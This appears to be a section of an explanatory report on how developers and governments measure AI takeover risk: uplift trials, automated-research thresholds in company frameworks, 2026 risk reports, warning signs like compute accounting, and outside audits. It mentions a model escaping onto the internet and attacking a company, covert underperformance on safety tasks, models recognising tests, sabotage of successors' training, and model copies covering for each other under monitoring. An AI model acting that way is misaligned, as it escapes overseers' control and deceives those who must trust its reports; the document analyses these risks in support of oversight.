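Barnett and colleagues would rather rely on experience than on forecasts. They point out that cars and planes became safer because engineers kept finding faults and correcting them. They expect AI to develop gradually, with a long stage in which it is hard to control but can't take over the world. They compare AI at this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that safety methods tested on an AI too weak to take over must work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so.

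People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, survive it, and have time to make changes before the next one. Companies and governments would probably get many such chances while robots and factories spread over a decade or more. They would get far fewer if an AI hid its failures, or if automated AI research took it from weak to very strong within months.

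## What can developers and governments measure instead?

An AI's ability to help with weapons is easier to measure than the other abilities it might use to disempower humanity, because researchers can give the same task to people with and without an AI and compare the results. For most other routes to disempowerment, developers instead measure how much AI research their models can do, and treat fast progress there as a warning about dangers they can't test directly.

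### Measuring help with weapons

In an uplift trial, people with similar training work on the same task, some with an AI model and some without. Graders mark the answers, and the uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. *AI and Biological Risk* discusses an Anthropic trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The group without the model scored 25%, and the group with it scored 2.53 times as much. Anthropic judged this uplift low enough to keep the risk acceptable, but too high to rule out a need for stronger safeguards.

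Even this simple comparison is open to dispute. Anthropic had set its limit at an uplift of 5, but five times 25% is 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or nobody could have reached the limit. Anthropic also didn't say exactly how skilled the participants were.

Testing whether a model helps experts is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but this is not a measured difference between two groups. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz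 agreed that the model hadn't reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, but wanted to know what number would have reached it.

Graders in these trials know a good deal about what a correct answer looks like. They would have no correct answer to compare with a plan to make two governments distrust each other. Experts could rate its plausibility, but they already disagree about the published stories, and nobody can carry out the plan to see who was right. For a plan to grow an industrial base, experts could check the arithmetic and parts lists, but not whether suppliers and governments would cooperate for ten years.

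Manipulation is easier to test. The persuasion experiments of 2026 measured people's opinions before and after a conversation, and researchers could run a similar test on officials who have a deceptive AI adviser in a simulated crisis. Because the researchers invented the crisis, they would know which of the adviser's claims were false and could count how often officials acted on them. The test would miss influence that builds up over years.

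### A threshold that stands in for other dangers

The main substitute is a capability threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains the idea most fully. The threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

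For now, Anthropic tests only for the ability to do AI research. It expects current systems to be relatively strong in this field and finds this ability easier to assess than the others. It also argues that faster AI research alone could bring on every other danger very quickly. The threshold can therefore provide warning of a route that nobody has thought of, if that route needs much better AI than exists today.

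A model can cross the threshold in two ways. Either it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring a gain of

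9 × 9 = 81 times

so progress has doubled in speed when a company achieves this in one year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough, since they also need computers for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI would have to speed up the researchers' own work about tenfold.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If AI doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway self-improvement. That is sensible if runaway progress is the only concern, but it makes the threshold a worse proxy for risk from the other routes. The AI in this example would be just as good at designing robots with or without the chip shortage.

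### How the frameworks compare

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it crosses the research threshold, it plans to:

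- run ambitious security research projects
- log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious activity by people or AIs
- test its models' alignment and its own safeguards
- publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry, including that each company make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Its promise to delay development until it can make such an argument itself applies only in limited circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but because the promise is limited, crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a pause.

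OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

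Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, likewise has separate levels for accelerating AI research and for fully automating it. The company also added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is organized around kinds of risk. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk in advance, test their most advanced models against them, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also report to the EU's AI Office. The code has no separate category for automated AI research, which it treats as a possible source of loss of control.

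| Framework | What triggers the top research threshold | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can replace its researchers, or AI makes progress twice as fast | No category | A category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast | Separate risk levels since May 2026 | Separate risk levels since May 2026 |
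| Google DeepMind | AI can automate the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | A separate level | An exploratory approach to misaligned AI |
| EU code | No separate threshold | A required category | A required category |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its main framework in April 2025. The same update added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities, copy itself or prevent a shutdown, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) then set out separate risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control. It was published to explain how the company's practices match new legal requirements, including the EU code and a Californian law, so regulation has probably made manipulation more prominent in OpenAI's plans.

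The code's category covers manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers as well as whole populations. It comes closer to covering the danger of an AI that advises a president badly than any threshold for AI research does.

Anthropic's category for misaligned AI also has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict what form a global catastrophe would take. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage, such as interfering with the training of their successors. Anthropic wants developers to show either that their models can't do this unnoticed or that they have no tendency to try.

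### What the risk reports for 2026 models conclude

Anthropic concluded that none of the models it released in 2026 had crossed its research threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to establish. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out for Claude Opus 4.6 took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in that month's risk report, and later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was not close to being able to replace its research staff.

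Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal system called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also reported that models did so well on its clearest tests that the tests no longer showed improvements.

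Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that could take the place of scarce experts. The company thought its models might already give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to describe the danger more accurately. Even so, outsiders get a less reliable warning from a threshold that a developer can redefine as its models approach it.

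Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the year's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic supports the "low" rating with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a model could cause harm. The last of these is the hardest to defend if an AI could find a plan that people haven't thought of. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that a model may even perform below its ability without disclosing it.

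In September, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low for Claude Fable 5.1, because the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up research no more than earlier trends suggested. In November, an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

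That month, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of the company, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic had already met it. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The threshold is a twofold speed-up, and METR's estimate is too close to that and too uncertain to show clearly whether Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic could reasonably disagree with METR about whether progress had doubled, but it would be unwise to postpone safeguards until the figure was certain.

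There is a similar dispute about OpenAI's cybersecurity levels. After one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, some experts told Fortune (2026) that the model must have reached the Critical level. Another suggested that Critical might require a more severe attack, such as one that gave the model deep control over an operating system. OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but announced that, based on test results and expert opinions, it could not rule out Critical for a newer model.

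Outsiders have had less chance to check OpenAI's claims about self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that several outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI's published account of the model lists none that tested self-improvement. If AI research ability is used as a proxy for dangers that nobody can test, it needs at least as much outside testing as biology and cybersecurity.

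### Too early or too late?

The research threshold could give a false alarm if AI automated most of a company's research but remained a poor judge of what a rival government would do. The company would then pay for expensive security and monitoring before its AI could carry out most of the plans in this debate. The early spending might still be justified, because the same AI could soon help to build one with better judgement. But after several false alarms, companies and governments might start to ignore new ones.

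A late warning would be worse. In 2026, general-purpose models could already out-argue debating champions but still failed at much of AI research. Persuasion therefore came first, though it is only one part of political skill. An AI could give officials bad advice in a crisis without being able to automate research, and an army could put an AI in charge of weapons long before the AI could design a better version of itself.

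Confirming that progress has accelerated also takes time. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. At double speed, the same gain takes six months, so a company that waited six months for clear evidence would have a year's worth of further progress to deal with. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. OpenAI's measure is slower because it requires rapid progress to last several months, although a superhuman research scientist would trigger the same level immediately.

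The threshold also depends on where the AI runs. A model that speeds up research at a company with hundreds of thousands of chips may barely speed it up at a smaller company or for a thief who has stolen a copy, though it would be just as persuasive in all three cases.

Automated research is probably a good warning sign for nanomachines, which would take a great deal of research, and for rapid growth in robotics. It is a poor one for attempts to influence leaders or start a war, so relying on it alone would be a mistake. Separate tests of manipulation would help here, but nobody has a good test of long-term strategy.

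### Warning signs that several routes share

Governments and companies can also watch for things that an AI would need whichever route it took. The most useful is computing power. In Karnofsky's example, one copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. If a chip can do 10¹⁵, a data centre with 100,000 chips could secretly run

1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10,000 copies

on just 1% of them. Its owner would have to account for nearly all of its computing to be confident that nothing like this was happening. One way is to compare the electricity the chips use with the jobs in the records. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its logs, which makes sense given how many there are, but copies of one model might cover for each other. A different model and some human checks would make that harder.

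Unexplained spending is another sign. An AI would have to pay for a hidden laboratory, a front company or a few human helpers. Banks already ask who owns an account, and companies that rent out computers could ask similar questions. Inside an AI company, auditors could match each payment and large computing job to a project that a person had approved. But small sums would be easy to miss when one researcher's agents can cost $23,000 a day.

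The production of chips and robots is easier to see. Very few factories make advanced chips, and a rush to build humanoid robots would cause an early shortage of gearboxes. But production figures show how much machines could do, not what an AI intends to do with them. It would be more informative to know how long a factory could run without people and how long people could run a power grid without AI. Operators could measure both with regular drills. If the first time rose from days to months while the second fell from months to hours, people would be losing their ability to switch the machines off, even if no AI had done anything suspicious.

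Armed forces could track how often claims written by AI reach military decisions, as one such claim did in the case of the Chinese ship. They could label these claims, trace each one to its original evidence, and count how many reached a commander before anyone had checked them. This would help against honest mistakes as well as forgeries, and it wouldn't require anyone to know whether an AI was misaligned.

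These signs are most useful for detecting an AI that acts in secret. If people had given an AI money, computers and factories, most of its activity would look normal, so governments would also have to decide beforehand how much control to hand over.

### What outside auditors can see

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out part of a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

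How much auditors can find out depends heavily on what a company lets them see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored their review but did neither, and they made only small changes in response to its comments. Still, reviewers in this position can check the report's argument but cannot look for evidence missing from it.

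METR saw far more internal data for its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted heavily, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The access mattered because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump, but the data on internal models rule this out.

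Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules for choosing reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. But it requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the report covering it is heavily redacted, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. A trust that helps to oversee the company can also demand a review, though The Next Web reported in August that the trust hadn't done so. The new audits would be more useful if they didn't depend on a company first deciding that its own model was dangerous. Auditors would also need access to computing and financial records to look for hidden copies or unexplained payments, and a review of a risk report doesn't provide that access.
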